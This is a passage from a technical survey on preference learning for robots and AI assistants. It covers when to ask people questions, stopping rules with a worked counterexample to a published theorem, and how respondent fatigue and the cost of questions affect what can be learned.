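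decisions, where d measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities of illness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. If every case is certain, d is 0 and no number of decisions will do. A learner that could choose its cases would need far fewer. By halving the range each time, it could reach the same precision with four noiseless answers.

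Risky choices therefore reveal how much better one outcome is than another, which noiseless comparisons of guaranteed outcomes cannot. Skalse and colleagues show that a learner who knows a person's preferences between all gambles over complete trajectories can determine the reward function except for its unit, potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable moves. But gambles still can't reveal preferences about a feature missing from every outcome offered, such as the vase.

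A learner can still find c despite some biases. Laidlaw and Russell prove this for a decision-maker who ignores part of the evidence, like a hurried doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which evidence the person ignores, it needs no more decisions than the formula above gives. Otherwise, it needs further assumptions, and the number of decisions grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the learner assumes that the person makes the best decision they can with the evidence they use.

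A more serious difficulty is that people may not weigh probabilities as the theory requires. An owner who refuses a 5% risk might value the vase very highly, or might treat 5% as if it were much more. Laidlaw and Russell assume that people maximise expected utility, and leave other theories of choice to future work. Their results also concern decisions people make in practice. They warn that people may answer differently when someone merely describes the options, as a robot asking about risk would have to do.

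### Directing attention to neglected features

Sometimes the query set already includes the right feature, but the person does not attend to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and its distance from a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have too much else to think about. The demonstrations depend on the feature's weight multiplied by its own β, the attention the person gives it. If either is zero, so is the product, and the demonstrations look the same in both cases.

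Their robot looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next, since people keep a feature steady when they are trying to control it. It compares this variation with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not pursue the feature, and uses a language model to filter out features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then tells the person that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. If the distance still varies freely when the person is thinking about it, they probably do not care.

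In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons and added the new starting probabilities and the explanations described earlier. To set the starting probabilities, the robot discards what it inferred about the neglected features, so that information gain favours questions about them. They simulated an arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, with one or two neglected features. Over all 20 combinations, the new starting probabilities alone improved the learned behaviour's reward by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any combination was the 30.8% mentioned earlier, which came after four queries.

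The explanations helped less with simulated users. With two neglected features, adding explanations to the new starting probabilities made little difference. With one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. When the robot kept its original starting probabilities, it eventually learned less well with explanations than without them.

People benefited much more than simulated users did. Twelve participants each answered ten queries for each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions: with the new starting probabilities, with explanations, with both, and with neither. Each change alone improved the learned reward by a similar amount. The average improvement was 1.36 times its standard deviation across participants for the starting probabilities, 1.55 times for the explanations, and 5.84 times for both together. One probable reason for the contrast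 is that simulated users weighed every feature equally unless the robot told them otherwise, while real people may overlook some. However, the study favoured the method, because the researchers told participants what the robot's goals should be and gave the robot a correct list of the neglected features.

Directing a person's attention to a feature helps distinguish whether they do not care about it or had overlooked it, but it can make other hypotheses answer-equivalent. While the owner looks only at the laptop, their answers do not depend on how much a tilted cup matters to them, so hypotheses that differ only in the weight on tilt become answer-equivalent. Comparing two clips that keep the same distance from the laptop then provides no information. The robot learns that the laptop matters, but not how to balance it against everything else. This explains the decline in the simulations,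 where the weight on the neglected feature kept growing at the expense of the others.

One participant in the user study noticed the same problem and was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should widen its instructions as the neglected features become clearer, but they have not yet tested when or by how much.

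## Rules for when to stop asking

Even with better questions, a learner has to stop asking at some point and act. It can stop when it knows enough for the decision it faces, or when it can learn nothing more from its questions. It can also stop when the remaining questions are useful but would burden the person more than the answers are worth.

The robot's next step should depend on why it stopped asking. If it knows enough, it can proceed with the task. If it has no useful questions left, it may need to act cautiously or look for a new kind of question. If the questions would burden the owner too much, it should reconsider asking them when the stakes rise or the owner has more time.

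### Why low information gain is ambiguous

Even the best question can have a low information gain, either because the learner knows enough or because no available question can separate the remaining hypotheses, so a low gain alone is not a good reason to stop asking. Suppose the owner, whose answers are 90% accurate, has said "careful" all four times the robot asked about carrying style. The odds against fast carrying are now 6,561 to 1, and asking again would yield about 0.0004 bits. That gain is the same whether or not the next room contains the vase, but the robot is ready to start work only if it doesn't. If the vase is there, the robot still does not know whether to take the shortcut.

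The entropy of the posterior and the remaining regret also help to separate these cases. The remaining regret is the reward the robot expects to lose by acting before it knows the true hypothesis, and it equals the value of perfect information.

| Situation | Best information gain (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Remaining regret | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style settled, vase known not to matter | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | The robot knows enough |
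| Style settled, vase unknown, no vase in the room | 0.0004 | 1.002 | 0.0002 | The robot knows enough for this room |
| Style settled, vase unknown, vase in the room | 0.0004 | 1.002 | 0.5 | No question can help with the route |
| Nothing asked yet, no vase in the room, each question costs 0.6 | 0.531 | 2 | 0.5 | Asking costs too much |

Entropy measures the robot's uncertainty about the vase, whether or not the vase affects the current job. Remaining regret shows whether it does, but not whether asking would help. It is 0.5 both for a robot that cannot ask about the vase and for one that has not yet asked about carrying style. Only the information gain distinguishes these two robots. In the last row, no series of questions is worthwhile, because each question carries a penalty of 0.6 and even the clairvoyant's answer would gain the robot only 0.5.

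### Subtracting the cost from the information gain

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a stopping rule that weighs a query's information gain against its cost. The cost c(q) of a query q might reflect how long it takes to answer, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard it is to interpret. The robot picks the query with the highest information gain minus cost, and stops when this difference is negative for every query. Because information gain is measured in bits, the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

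They present the rule as a theorem: a robot that uses information gain should stop if and only if the best net gain is negative. Half of this is easy to prove. If some question has a net gain of zero or more, asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping at once. The other half has to show that a series of questions cannot pay off when no single question does. Write I(y; h) for the information gain that a question would have if the robot asked it now. For any k further questions, the proof runs

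total information − total cost ≤ Σ [I(yᵢ; h) − c(qᵢ)] ≤ k · max [I(y; h) − c(q)] < 0

The total information is the sum of the gains from the k answers, each measured after the answers before it. The first step replaces each of these gains with the gain the same question would have now. The replacement cannot make the sum smaller, because answers overlap: on average, earlier answers have already revealed part of what a later one would. The second step replaces every question with the one that has the best net gain. If even that question loses, so does the whole series. (The proof treats costs as fixed, but costs that rise as the person tires would only strengthen this step.)

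The researchers tested the rule with simulated users on the four tasks they had used to compare information gain with volume removal. In the main test, the cost of a query was

c(q) = ε − largest feature difference + second-largest feature difference

where the differences are between the two options, ignoring sign. A query is cheaper if its options differ mainly in one feature, which may make it easier to interpret. The constant ε sets the general price level, so it largely determines when the robot stops.

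To choose ε, the researchers simulated 100 users. For each user, they found the first question at which the robot's alignment with the user's true weights had stayed within a band 0.02 wide for three questions in a row, then calculated the ε that would make the best net gain zero at that question. They used the average of these values as ε in a test on 100 new simulated users. On all four tasks, the robot stopped near the point where its accumulated information minus cost was highest. A test with the same cost for every query, tuned in the same way, gave similar results.

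These results show that a price tuned on some simulated users also works for others. But the researchers chose the price to make the robot stop when its learning levelled off, so the results do not show that the rule stops at the right time when the price reflects what a person's time is worth. Finding the point where learning levels off also requires the true weights, which are available only in a simulation. And because the band could lie at any height, an alignment stuck at 0.6 because further queries could not improve it would count just as much as one that had settled at 0.95. A price tuned in this way can therefore make the robot stop because it has run out of useful questions, even if it has not learned enough.

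### Where the proof fails

The first step of the proof is valid when the robot fixes its questions in advance. A robot that chooses each question based on the last answer can do better, but the proof does not cover that case.

Suppose a robot will paint a study and a bedroom, each green or white. The owner has a firm colour preference for one room and does not care about the other. The robot does not know which room matters or which colour the owner wants there, so it has four equally likely hypotheses and 2 bits of uncertainty.

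The robot can ask which room matters, and the owner answers this correctly 89% of the time. The information gain is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits. The robot can also ask about the colour of one room, such as the study. The owner always answers correctly if the study matters and picks a colour at random if it doesn't. The robot cannot predict the answer, so H(answer) is 1 bit. The answer is random half the time, so the subtracted term is 0.5 bits. The gain is again 0.50 bits, and by symmetry it is the same for asking about the bedroom.

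If each question carries a penalty of 0.51 bits, every question has a net gain of about −0.01 bits, so the robot stops under the rule. But if the robot asks which room matters and the owner says the study, the study then has an 89% chance of being the room that matters, and a question about its colour is worth 0.89 bits. If the owner says the bedroom, a question about the bedroom's colour is worth the same. The two answers together provide 0.50 + 0.89 = 1.39 bits, for a total penalty of 1.02 bits.

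| Plan | Information (bits) | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask which room matters | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Ask about the colour of one room | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| Ask which room matters, then always ask about the study | 1.00 | 1.02 | −0.02 |
| Ask which room matters, then ask about the room the owner named | 1.39 | 1.02 | 0.37 |

The theorem holds for the plan that always asks about the study. Its second question is worth 0.89 bits if the owner named the study and 0.11 if the owner named the bedroom, for an average of 0.50, the same as at the start. The proof relies on this average. A robot that waits for the first answer before choosing its second question can do better than the average, because it can always ask the question that has become worth 0.89 bits. For any penalty between 0.51 and 0.69 bits per question, the rule stops even though choosing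 questions this way would gain more than the total penalty.

The problem can arise with only one kind of question. If answers to the carrying-style question are 90% accurate, asking it again after one "careful" reply has an expected gain of 0.211 bits. That is less than the penalty of 0.25 bits per question, so the rule stops there. But the next reply has an 18% chance of being "fast", which would return the robot to even odds and make a third question worth 0.531 bits, or 0.281 after the penalty. If the robot asks a second time, and a third time only if the replies conflict, its expected net gain is −0.039 + 0.18 × 0.281 = 0.012 bits. This gain is small, but under the theorem there should be none.

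Bıyık and colleagues restated the theorem, with the same proof, in their 2020 journal article. They also say there that information gain is "only submodular, but not *adaptive* submodular": a question's gain cannot rise on average as answers accumulate, but it can rise after a particular answer. They dropped their guarantee for the one-step rule for this reason, but did not apply the caveat to the stopping theorem, where it matters just as much. Bıyık's 2022 thesis also contains both the theorem and the caveat.

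The half of the theorem about when to continue is still correct, so the rule can stop too early but never too late by its own measure. A simple check can confirm some of its decisions to stop. No series of answers can provide more information than the posterior's entropy, so stopping is right if even the lowest question cost exceeds that entropy. In the painting example, the entropy is 2 bits and a question's cost is 0.51, so the check doesn't confirm stopping and the robot has to look further ahead.

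It is not clear how much information robots lose in practice by stopping early. The simulations followed the questions that the one-step rule chose, so they could not show whether the rule had missed a better plan.

### A question that is worth nothing on its own

A robot that uses one-step value of information can also stop asking too early. Suppose the owner has moved the vase into the room where the robot records its clips, so the robot can now ask whether the vase matters. The answers are 90% accurate, and the robot starts with a 50% probability that the vase matters. As before, the shortcut has a reward of 1 if the vase does not matter and −10 if it does, and the detour always has a reward of 0.

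One answer provides 0.531 bits. But even if the owner says the vase does not matter, there is still a 10% chance that it does. The robot should take the shortcut only if that chance is below 1/11, or about 9%, so it takes the detour whatever the owner says. The question therefore has a value of 0, and a robot following a one-step rule will not ask it if asking has any downside.

Now suppose the robot can ask twice, with independent errors. The chance that both replies say the vase does not matter is 0.41. After two such replies, the probability that it does matter is 1 in 82, and the shortcut has an expected payoff of 0.866. The two questions together are worth 0.41 × 0.866 = 0.355.

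If each question subtracts 0.1 from the value, always asking both leaves a net value of 0.355 − 0.2 = 0.155. The robot can do better by asking the second question only if the first reply says the vase does not matter. If the first reply says the vase matters, a second answer could at most restore even odds, and the robot would still take the detour. Under this plan the robot asks the second question only half the time, so the expected deduction is 0.15 and the net value is 0.355 − 0.15 = 0.205.

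Looking two questions ahead would be enough here, but not in general. If the answers were less accurate or a broken vase were worse, the robot might need three or four agreeing replies before changing its route.

### Comparing stopping with continuing

The general remedy is to compare the value of stopping now with the continuation value, which is the value the learner expects if it asks another question and then makes good decisions about whether to go on. The learner calculates the continuation value by working backwards. If the robot can ask at most two questions about the vase, it first works out what it would do after each possible reply to the first question, then uses those results to decide whether to ask the first question.

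| Replies so far | Probability that the vase matters | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It does not matter" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.82 × 0.866 − 0.1 = 0.61 | Ask again |
| "It matters" | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | Stop |
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.61 − 0.1 = 0.205 | Ask |

In the first row, 0.82 is the chance that the second reply agrees with the first. The last row uses 0.61 for one possible reply and 0 for the other, because the robot would stop after that one. If there were no limit on questions, the robot could also start again whenever the two replies cancelled out, which would raise the net value to about 0.225.

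*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) applies the same comparison to scientific experiments. The learner can perform up to N experiments, and its payoff is the information gained minus their cost. Cheng and Huan prove that, for any fixed way of choosing the next experiment, the best rule is to stop exactly when the payoff from stopping is at least as high as the expected payoff from continuing. Like the calculation in the table, the proof works backwards from the last experiment allowed.

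The theorem does not require the learner to choose its experiments well. In the painting example, the robot could keep choosing questions by the one-step rule and would only have to change how it decides to stop. Asking which room matters has a gain of 0.5001 bits, compared with 0.5 for asking about a colour, so the one-step rule would pick the room question first and then ask about the room the owner named.

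Cheng and Huan argue that a fixed threshold is a poor substitute. They illustrate this with three simulated runs in which the learner stops once its payoff reaches 1.8. One run stops after the first experiment and misses the higher payoffs that come later. Another never reaches 1.8, so it continues past its best point. The third stops near its best point, but only by chance.

Exact backward calculation is feasible for two questions about a vase but not for long series with many possible answers. Cheng and Huan therefore use simulated data to train two neural networks, one to select experiments and one to estimate the continuation value. Training them together can make the procedure stop too early. The first network initially selects poor experiments, so the second underestimates the value of further experiments. The simulated runs then end before any useful later experiment, which leaves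 no data to correct the estimate. To prevent this, at the start of training Cheng and Huan override most of the decisions to stop, then gradually let more of them take effect.

The first test had a known solution. The learner measured a single unknown quantity, and one, two, three and four measurements provided 2.203, 2.547, 2.749 and 2.892 nats of information (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With no penalty for measuring, the learner should take as many measurements as it is allowed. With a penalty of 0.25 nats per measurement it should stop after two, and with a penalty of 0.5 it should stop after one. The trained learner came close to these solutions. But the second measurement adds 0.344 nats and the third 0.202, so a rule that stops when the next gain is smaller than the penalty would stop at the same points. The test therefore shows that the training works, but not that looking ahead helps.

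In a second test, the result of each measurement affected how useful the next would be. With a measurement penalty of 0.5, the learner stopped after about one measurement. A fixed-threshold rule usually took two and had a lower payoff.

Looking ahead could help more in the third test, where a moving sensor had up to four measurements to find the source of a contaminant and each move limited where it could go next. With a penalty of 0.5 per measurement, a learner trained without the precaution against early stopping took about 2.4 measurements on average. A learner trained with the precaution took slightly more than three and had a substantially higher payoff. In one example with the same source, the first learner stopped after two measurements with a payoff of −0.564, while the second took three and had a payoff of 2.198. When the penalty was 0.8 per measurement, the two learners still stopped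 at different times but had similar payoffs.

These were all simulated physical experiments, and Cheng and Huan mainly compared their rule with fixed thresholds, not with one-step net gain. The theorem applies equally to preference questions, but the tests do not show how much a household robot would gain by planning ahead.

### Stopping when the remaining loss is small

Another approach is to set a limit on how bad the robot's current plan can be, and stop asking once the plan is probably within that limit under the posterior. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) develops a rule of this kind for robots that learn from demonstrations.

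They first put regret on a scale that people can interpret:

normalised regret = (best policy's reward − robot's reward) / (best policy's reward − random policy's reward)

A regret of 0 means that the robot does as well as possible, and 1 means that it does no better than acting at random. A person can therefore ask for a regret of at most 0.1 without knowing the units of the reward function.

The true reward function is unknown, so the robot calculates the regret of its current policy under many reward functions drawn from the posterior. It then finds the level that the regret exceeds in only 5% of cases, called the 95% value-at-risk. The robot stops when the value-at-risk is below the person's limit.

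A limited sample might underestimate the value-at-risk, so the robot uses a more cautious figure. With 100 sampled reward functions, the simple estimate would be the 95th smallest regret. To be 95% confident of not underestimating, the robot uses the 99th smallest.

In simulation, the researchers compared this test with two simpler ones. One stopped when the robot's policy had not changed for several demonstrations. The other set some demonstrations aside and stopped when the policy matched them all. On two tasks with a limited number of situations, the value-at-risk test was almost always right about whether the robot's regret was within the limit, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the test that set some aside. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. On two tasks with continuous movement, the value-at-risk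 test needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative.

Stopping once the policy is stable fails because several demonstrations in a row may contain much the same information, so the policy stays the same although the robot has learned little. Low information gain is ambiguous for the same reason.

Eleven people then taught robots on the two simpler tasks, without knowing which test the robot was using. The value-at-risk test required demonstrations in 22% of the situations on one task and 25% on the other, while the alternatives required them in 45% to 69%. Participants also rated its policies slightly higher on average, but those differences were not statistically significant. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teachers, perhaps because people chose more informative examples. The test worked well even though 14% of people's demonstrations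 on one task and 8% on the other were mistaken.

In simulation, the robot needed about 13% fewer demonstrations when it could choose where to request them. Trinh and colleagues also tried a different goal, in which the robot stops once it is confident that its policy beats an existing one by a chosen margin. This goal can be easier to reach when some uncertainty will never go away. For example, if both policies take the detour around the vase, not knowing whether the vase matters doesn't affect the difference between them.

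### A limit on loss, with a cap on questions

When the learner only has to pick the best of a list, it can calculate a similar limit more directly. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes a method in which people compare two alternatives at a time and say how many times better one is than the other. After each answer, the system updates its ranking, then asks for a comparison between the leader and the highest-ranked alternative that the leader has not yet been compared with.

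The person chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, meaning that an alternative worth at least 95% as much as the best one is good enough. The system then calculates

bound = Σ P(alternative j exceeds the leader by more than the tolerance, given the answers)

where the sum runs over every alternative except the leader. The true probability that the leader falls short cannot be higher than this sum. It may be much lower, because the sum counts the same possibility more than once when several alternatives might beat the leader. The system stops when the bound is 10% or less.

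This bound still holds when the system chooses questions based on earlier answers, although the proof about net information gain does not. The bound describes what the system should believe given the answers it has received, and the choice of questions depended only on those answers. The proof about net gain was about what future questions could achieve, which depends on how the system chooses them.

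In one published example with seven drinks, the system begins with six comparisons. With no tolerance, the bound starts at 35%, then falls to 14% and 5% after the next two answers. The system can stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

The researchers also recommend a cap on questions. In their main test of the method, a simulated person first answered as many comparisons as there were alternatives, and the system could then ask up to twice that many more. The tolerance was 5%.

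| Alternatives | Noise in the answers | Extra questions (average / cap) | Runs stopped by the bound | Runs stopped by the cap | Loss above tolerance when the bound stopped the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Low | 14.0 / 22 | 68% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 11 | Medium | 16.4 / 22 | 51% | 49% | 1.8% |
| 11 | High | 18.2 / 22 | 36% | 64% | 7.6% |
| 15 | Low | 20.2 / 30 | 70% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 15 | Medium | 23.7 / 30 | 49% | 51% | 3.5% |
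| 15 | High | 26.6 / 30 | 28% | 72% | 9.5% |

The method saved 11% to 36% of the extra questions. When the bound stopped a run, the loss from the chosen alternative exceeded the tolerated level in fewer than 10% of cases, as intended, although the margin of error extends above 10% in the two high-noise settings. Staying below 10% depended on the system starting with a cautious guess about how noisy the answers would be. With a more optimistic guess, the rates in the high-noise settings rose above 17%.

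Most runs with high noise ended at the cap. The system still names a leader in those runs, but it has not shown that the leader is good enough. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore have it report whether it stopped because it met the bound, reached the cap or ran out of comparisons.

Asking for every comparison might not have helped much. In a separate test with 15 alternatives and high noise, the system found the best alternative in 65.2% of runs after 45 comparisons and in 67.5% after all 105. It was still wrong about a third of the time with all the answers because it asked for each comparison only once.

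### Bounds that no answer can meet

A noisy comparison becomes more reliable if the person can answer it repeatedly, but asking again does not reduce residual uncertainty, no matter how often the robot does it. The robot in the room with the vase is an extreme case if its questions still show only rooms without vases.

Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the vase matters and plans to take the detour. If the vase does not matter, the best route has a reward of 1, the detour has a reward of 0, and a randomly chosen route has an average reward of 0.5. The robot's normalised regret is then (1 − 0) / (1 − 0.5) = 2, twice that of a robot choosing at random. No answer can change the 50% chance of this outcome, so the 95% value-at-risk remains 2. If the robot's only stopping rule is a limit of 0.1 on this value, it will never stop asking. The same happens whenever the starting probability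 that the vase matters is between 5% and 95%.

Trinh and colleagues see it as an advantage that the robot asks for more demonstrations when the ones it has are ambiguous. This helps when better demonstrations are possible, but when every available demonstration or question has the same ambiguity, the robot needs some other reason to stop.

The robot can also stop asking too early. If the designer gives the vase a 1% chance of mattering, the robot plans to take the shortcut and has no regret in 99% of cases. Its 95% value-at-risk is 0, so it passes the test without asking anything. Value-at-risk ignores how bad the rarest outcomes are, so the test misses the 1% chance of losing 10 units. The result depends on the designer's guess rather than the owner's answers. A designer can detect this by changing the starting odds between answer-equivalent hypotheses and checking whether the robot still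 passes.

To avoid asking forever, the robot can check the reachable value described earlier, which is how much of its remaining regret any answers could remove. For the route past the vase, the remaining regret is 0.5 and the reachable value is 0, so the robot should stop even though it has not met its limit. It should also stop if the reachable value is positive but lower than the smallest penalty for asking a question, because no series of questions could then remove more regret than it adds in penalties.

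Calculating the reachable value can be difficult when there are many hypotheses. A simpler test for exhaustion is to check whether every query has zero information gain. Once this is true, it stays true as long as answers depend only on the hypothesis and the query. But a learner that estimates the gain from samples will rarely get exactly zero, so the designer has to allow a margin. If the margin is too wide, the robot will reject useful questions that yield little information per answer. For example, a margin of 0.1 bits would exclude the 0.072-bit question that reveals, over repeated replies, how strongly the owner prefers careful carrying. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the designer can avoid this problem by checking the feature differences directly.

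A cap on the number of questions is still useful in case these calculations are wrong or progress is very slow. But if the robot stops at a cap of 30 questions, the owner still doesn't know whether a thirty-first would have helped. If the robot has also run the exhaustion test, it can explain that none of its questions can settle whether the vase matters, and ask the owner to show it a room with a vase.

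## What questions cost the person who answers them

In the examples so far, a fixed penalty reduced the robot's reward for each question, such as by 0.1 units. To set a realistic penalty, a designer has to know how much of a burden a question is to the person, and whether their answers get worse as the questions go on.

### Time, effort, interruption and annoyance

A question takes time, perhaps twenty seconds to watch two clips. It also takes mental effort, which may depend more on how hard the clips are to compare than on how long they last. If the owner was busy, they also need a moment to get back to what they were doing. Too many questions are annoying, and Dong and colleagues warn that an assistant that asks too often may lose the user's trust. They add that some questions make people reveal private information, such as medical symptoms. The task may also have to wait for the reply.

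A single penalty per question hides these differences. Suppose the owner is at work and the robot sends questions by message. Each message carries a penalty of 0.15 units of reward for the interruption, and each answer adds 0.05 for effort. The robot is considering the two noisy questions about the vase that were worth 0.355 together. If it sends the second only when the first reply says that the vase does not matter, the expected penalty is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, which leaves a net value of 0.055. If it sends both in one message, the penalty is 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25, which leaves 0.105. One message is better, even though the second answer is useless half the time. If the whole 0.2 were for effort, combining the questions would save nothing, and the robot should ask one at a time.

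Tired or bored people may also answer less accurately. Unlike the other burdens of answering, this reduces what the robot can learn from every later question.

### Bits, minutes and dollars

The rule that subtracts answering time from information gain requires an exchange rate between minutes and bits, and no single rate suits every decision. Suppose a nonstop flight costs $3 more than one with a layover, and there is a 50% chance that the traveller would pay $5 to avoid the layover and a 50% chance that they don't mind it. Without asking, a booking assistant should choose the cheaper flight, because avoiding the layover is worth only $2.50 on average. With a noiseless answer, it could book the nonstop flight only for a traveller who would pay the $5, who would gain $2. The question is therefore worth 0.5 × $2 = $1.

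If the traveller values an hour at $30 and the answer takes 30 seconds, the time costs $0.25 and the assistant should ask. If the question would wake the traveller up, the assistant should probably book the cheaper flight without asking. If the fares and the traveller's $5 were ten times larger, the question would be worth $10 but would still provide 1 bit. An exchange rate between bits and dollars that suited the first booking would therefore be ten times too strict for the second.

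Value of information avoids this problem, although someone still has to put a price on the traveller's time. A traveller can more easily say what half a minute is worth to them in dollars than in bits.

### Fatigue as falling accuracy

For a question with two equally likely answers, the information gain is 1 minus the entropy of the person's error rate. The table shows how this gain falls as the person becomes less accurate. It also shows the value of asking the carrying-style question once when the robot knows nothing about the owner's taste.

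| Accuracy | Information gain (bits) | Value of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% removes about 95% of the information and three quarters of the value. The loss can be worse when the robot needs strong evidence. Two agreeing replies were enough for it to take the shortcut past the vase at 90% accuracy, but it would need six at 60%.

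If accuracy settles at 60%, more answers still help, but slowly. The robot would need to take a majority vote over about 40 independent answers to match the reliability of one answer at 90% accuracy.

If accuracy keeps falling, even an endless series of questions may add nothing after the first. In a deliberately steep case, the owner's β halves after every question. The first answer about carrying style is 90% accurate, and the next three are 75%, 63% and 57%. Each answer shifts the log odds by β times the reward difference, so the first shifts them by 2.2, the second by 1.1, the third by 0.55, and so on. However many questions the robot asks, the later shifts total less than 2.2, so they cannot outweigh the first, and the robot's choice of style stays 90% reliable.

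A robot that overlooks the fatigue does even worse. If it counts all answers equally and follows the majority, it picks the right style 87% of the time after three answers and 82% after five.

The robot should therefore ask the most valuable questions first. Suppose it has two independent questions like the carrying-style one, but the reward for getting the decision right is 10 for one and 1 for the other. The owner will answer whichever question comes first with 90% accuracy and the next with 60%. Asking about the higher-reward decision first is worth 10 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 = 4.1, while the reverse order is worth 1.4. Both orders provide 0.560 bits, so a robot that compares them by bits alone has no reason to prefer either.

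### What long series of choices do to people

Transport researchers have studied fatigue because they often ask people to make many hypothetical choices in a row, for example between train services. They estimate a scale factor, which plays the role of β. A lower scale factor means the person's choices fit the estimated preferences less closely.

The best-known evidence of fatigue comes from a Dutch railway survey. In *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, Bradley and Daly (1992) analysed 2,929 choices by 234 people. The interview software showed each person pairs drawn from nine train services, which differed in fare, travel time, transfers and comfort, until it could work out a complete ranking, after about 13 choices on average. The first pair was an obvious warm-up, so the researchers measured the scale relative to the second choice. The table applies some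 of their estimates to a choice that starts out 90% accurate.

| Choice | Scale factor | Equivalent accuracy | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.00 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5th | 0.74 | 83% | 0.35 |
| 10th | 0.63 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 12th | 0.37 | 69% | 0.11 |
| 15th and later | 0.24 | 63% | 0.05 |

The fall was uneven, and the scale was back at 0.59 for the 14th choice. Only some people reached the last choices, so part of the fall may reflect differences between them and the rest. The pairs came in random order, so harder pairs late in the interview cannot explain the fall. When Bradley and Daly replaced the answers with simulated ones that had constant noise, it disappeared. They advised against asking for more than about ten choices in one experiment.

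Fatigue made the answers noisier but hardly changed what they implied about people's priorities. The estimated value of an hour's travel time was 11.60 guilders without a correction for fatigue and 11.56 or 11.24 with one. Bradley and Daly suggest that the random order of the questions may have protected the result from fatigue. A robot that asks its most valuable questions first loses that protection. If it also assumes a constant β, it will mistake the noisier answers about later topics for weaker preferences.

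Rankings have a similar problem. In a second study, about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm ranked nine combinations of features in each of three exercises. By the eighth place, the scale had fallen to between 0.19 and 0.24 of its value for the first. Here the correction did change the estimated priorities, and in one exercise having to change buses became more important and travel time less so. A robot that asks for rankings, as Bıyık proposed for groups of people who disagree, should therefore give less weight to the order of the lower places.

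Other researchers have found less fatigue, or none. For *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, Savage and Waldman (2008) surveyed people by mail and online about high-speed internet service. Mail respondents answered consistently throughout, while the quality of the online answers declined.

In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) presented the largest challenge to the railway result, which Daly had helped report. They analysed five surveys from the United States, Denmark, Australia and Britain, with about 7,000 respondents in nine samples. Each person made between 8 and 16 choices in random order. No sample showed a steady fall in scale, and in some it rose. For one group of Atlanta drivers, the scale for the eighth choice was 1.23 times that for the first, enough to raise the accuracy of a choice from 90% to about 94%. Hess and colleagues interpret such rises as learning,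 since people may need a few choices to understand the task or work out what they want.

In a Danish sample, the scale dropped to 0.35 at the second choice and then partly recovered. The researchers traced this to people picking the option on the left in their first choice. Those first choices were easy to predict but revealed little about what people wanted, so answers with a high scale are not always informative.

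Hess and colleagues review earlier studies with equally mixed results. Some found no change over eight or nine choices, and others found that answers improved at first and then got worse. In one series of sixteen choices, the last was the most reliable.

The evidence does not support a fixed limit of ten questions. It gives more reason to vary the questions and start with an easy one. Hess and colleagues suggest that the railway passengers may have tired because the same nine services kept coming back. Preference learners may cause the same problem, since they can return to the same options repeatedly. For example, a robot that asks about carrying style five times in a row is closer to the railway interview than to the later surveys.

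Researchers who use people to label data for machine learning face the same problem. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that assigns each item to an annotator according to past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The system led to fewer labelling errors than one that ignored mood and fatigue. But the annotators were simulated, and the study assumed that fatigue began after 50 labels and increased with every 20 more, so the results don't show how quickly people tire.

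### An assistant that subtracts the cost of asking

REVOIR, the assistant described earlier, penalizes long messages. Dong and colleagues instead apply a fixed penalty per question, in the same units as the reward for a correct decision. Their assistant asks the question whose value of information most exceeds this penalty, and acts when no question's value exceeds it. A language model supplies the probabilities. It estimates how likely the user is to want each thing, predicts the user's reply in each case, and revises its estimates as if it had received that reply.

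The researchers tested the assistant with simulated users in four domains: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing a flight from a user's past choices, and shopping online from requests with details removed. The alternatives asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, let the model decide, or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried many settings for these alternatives, and the assistant matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions.

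The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on the animal and disease tasks together. The scores are rewards minus the cost of asking.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
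| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

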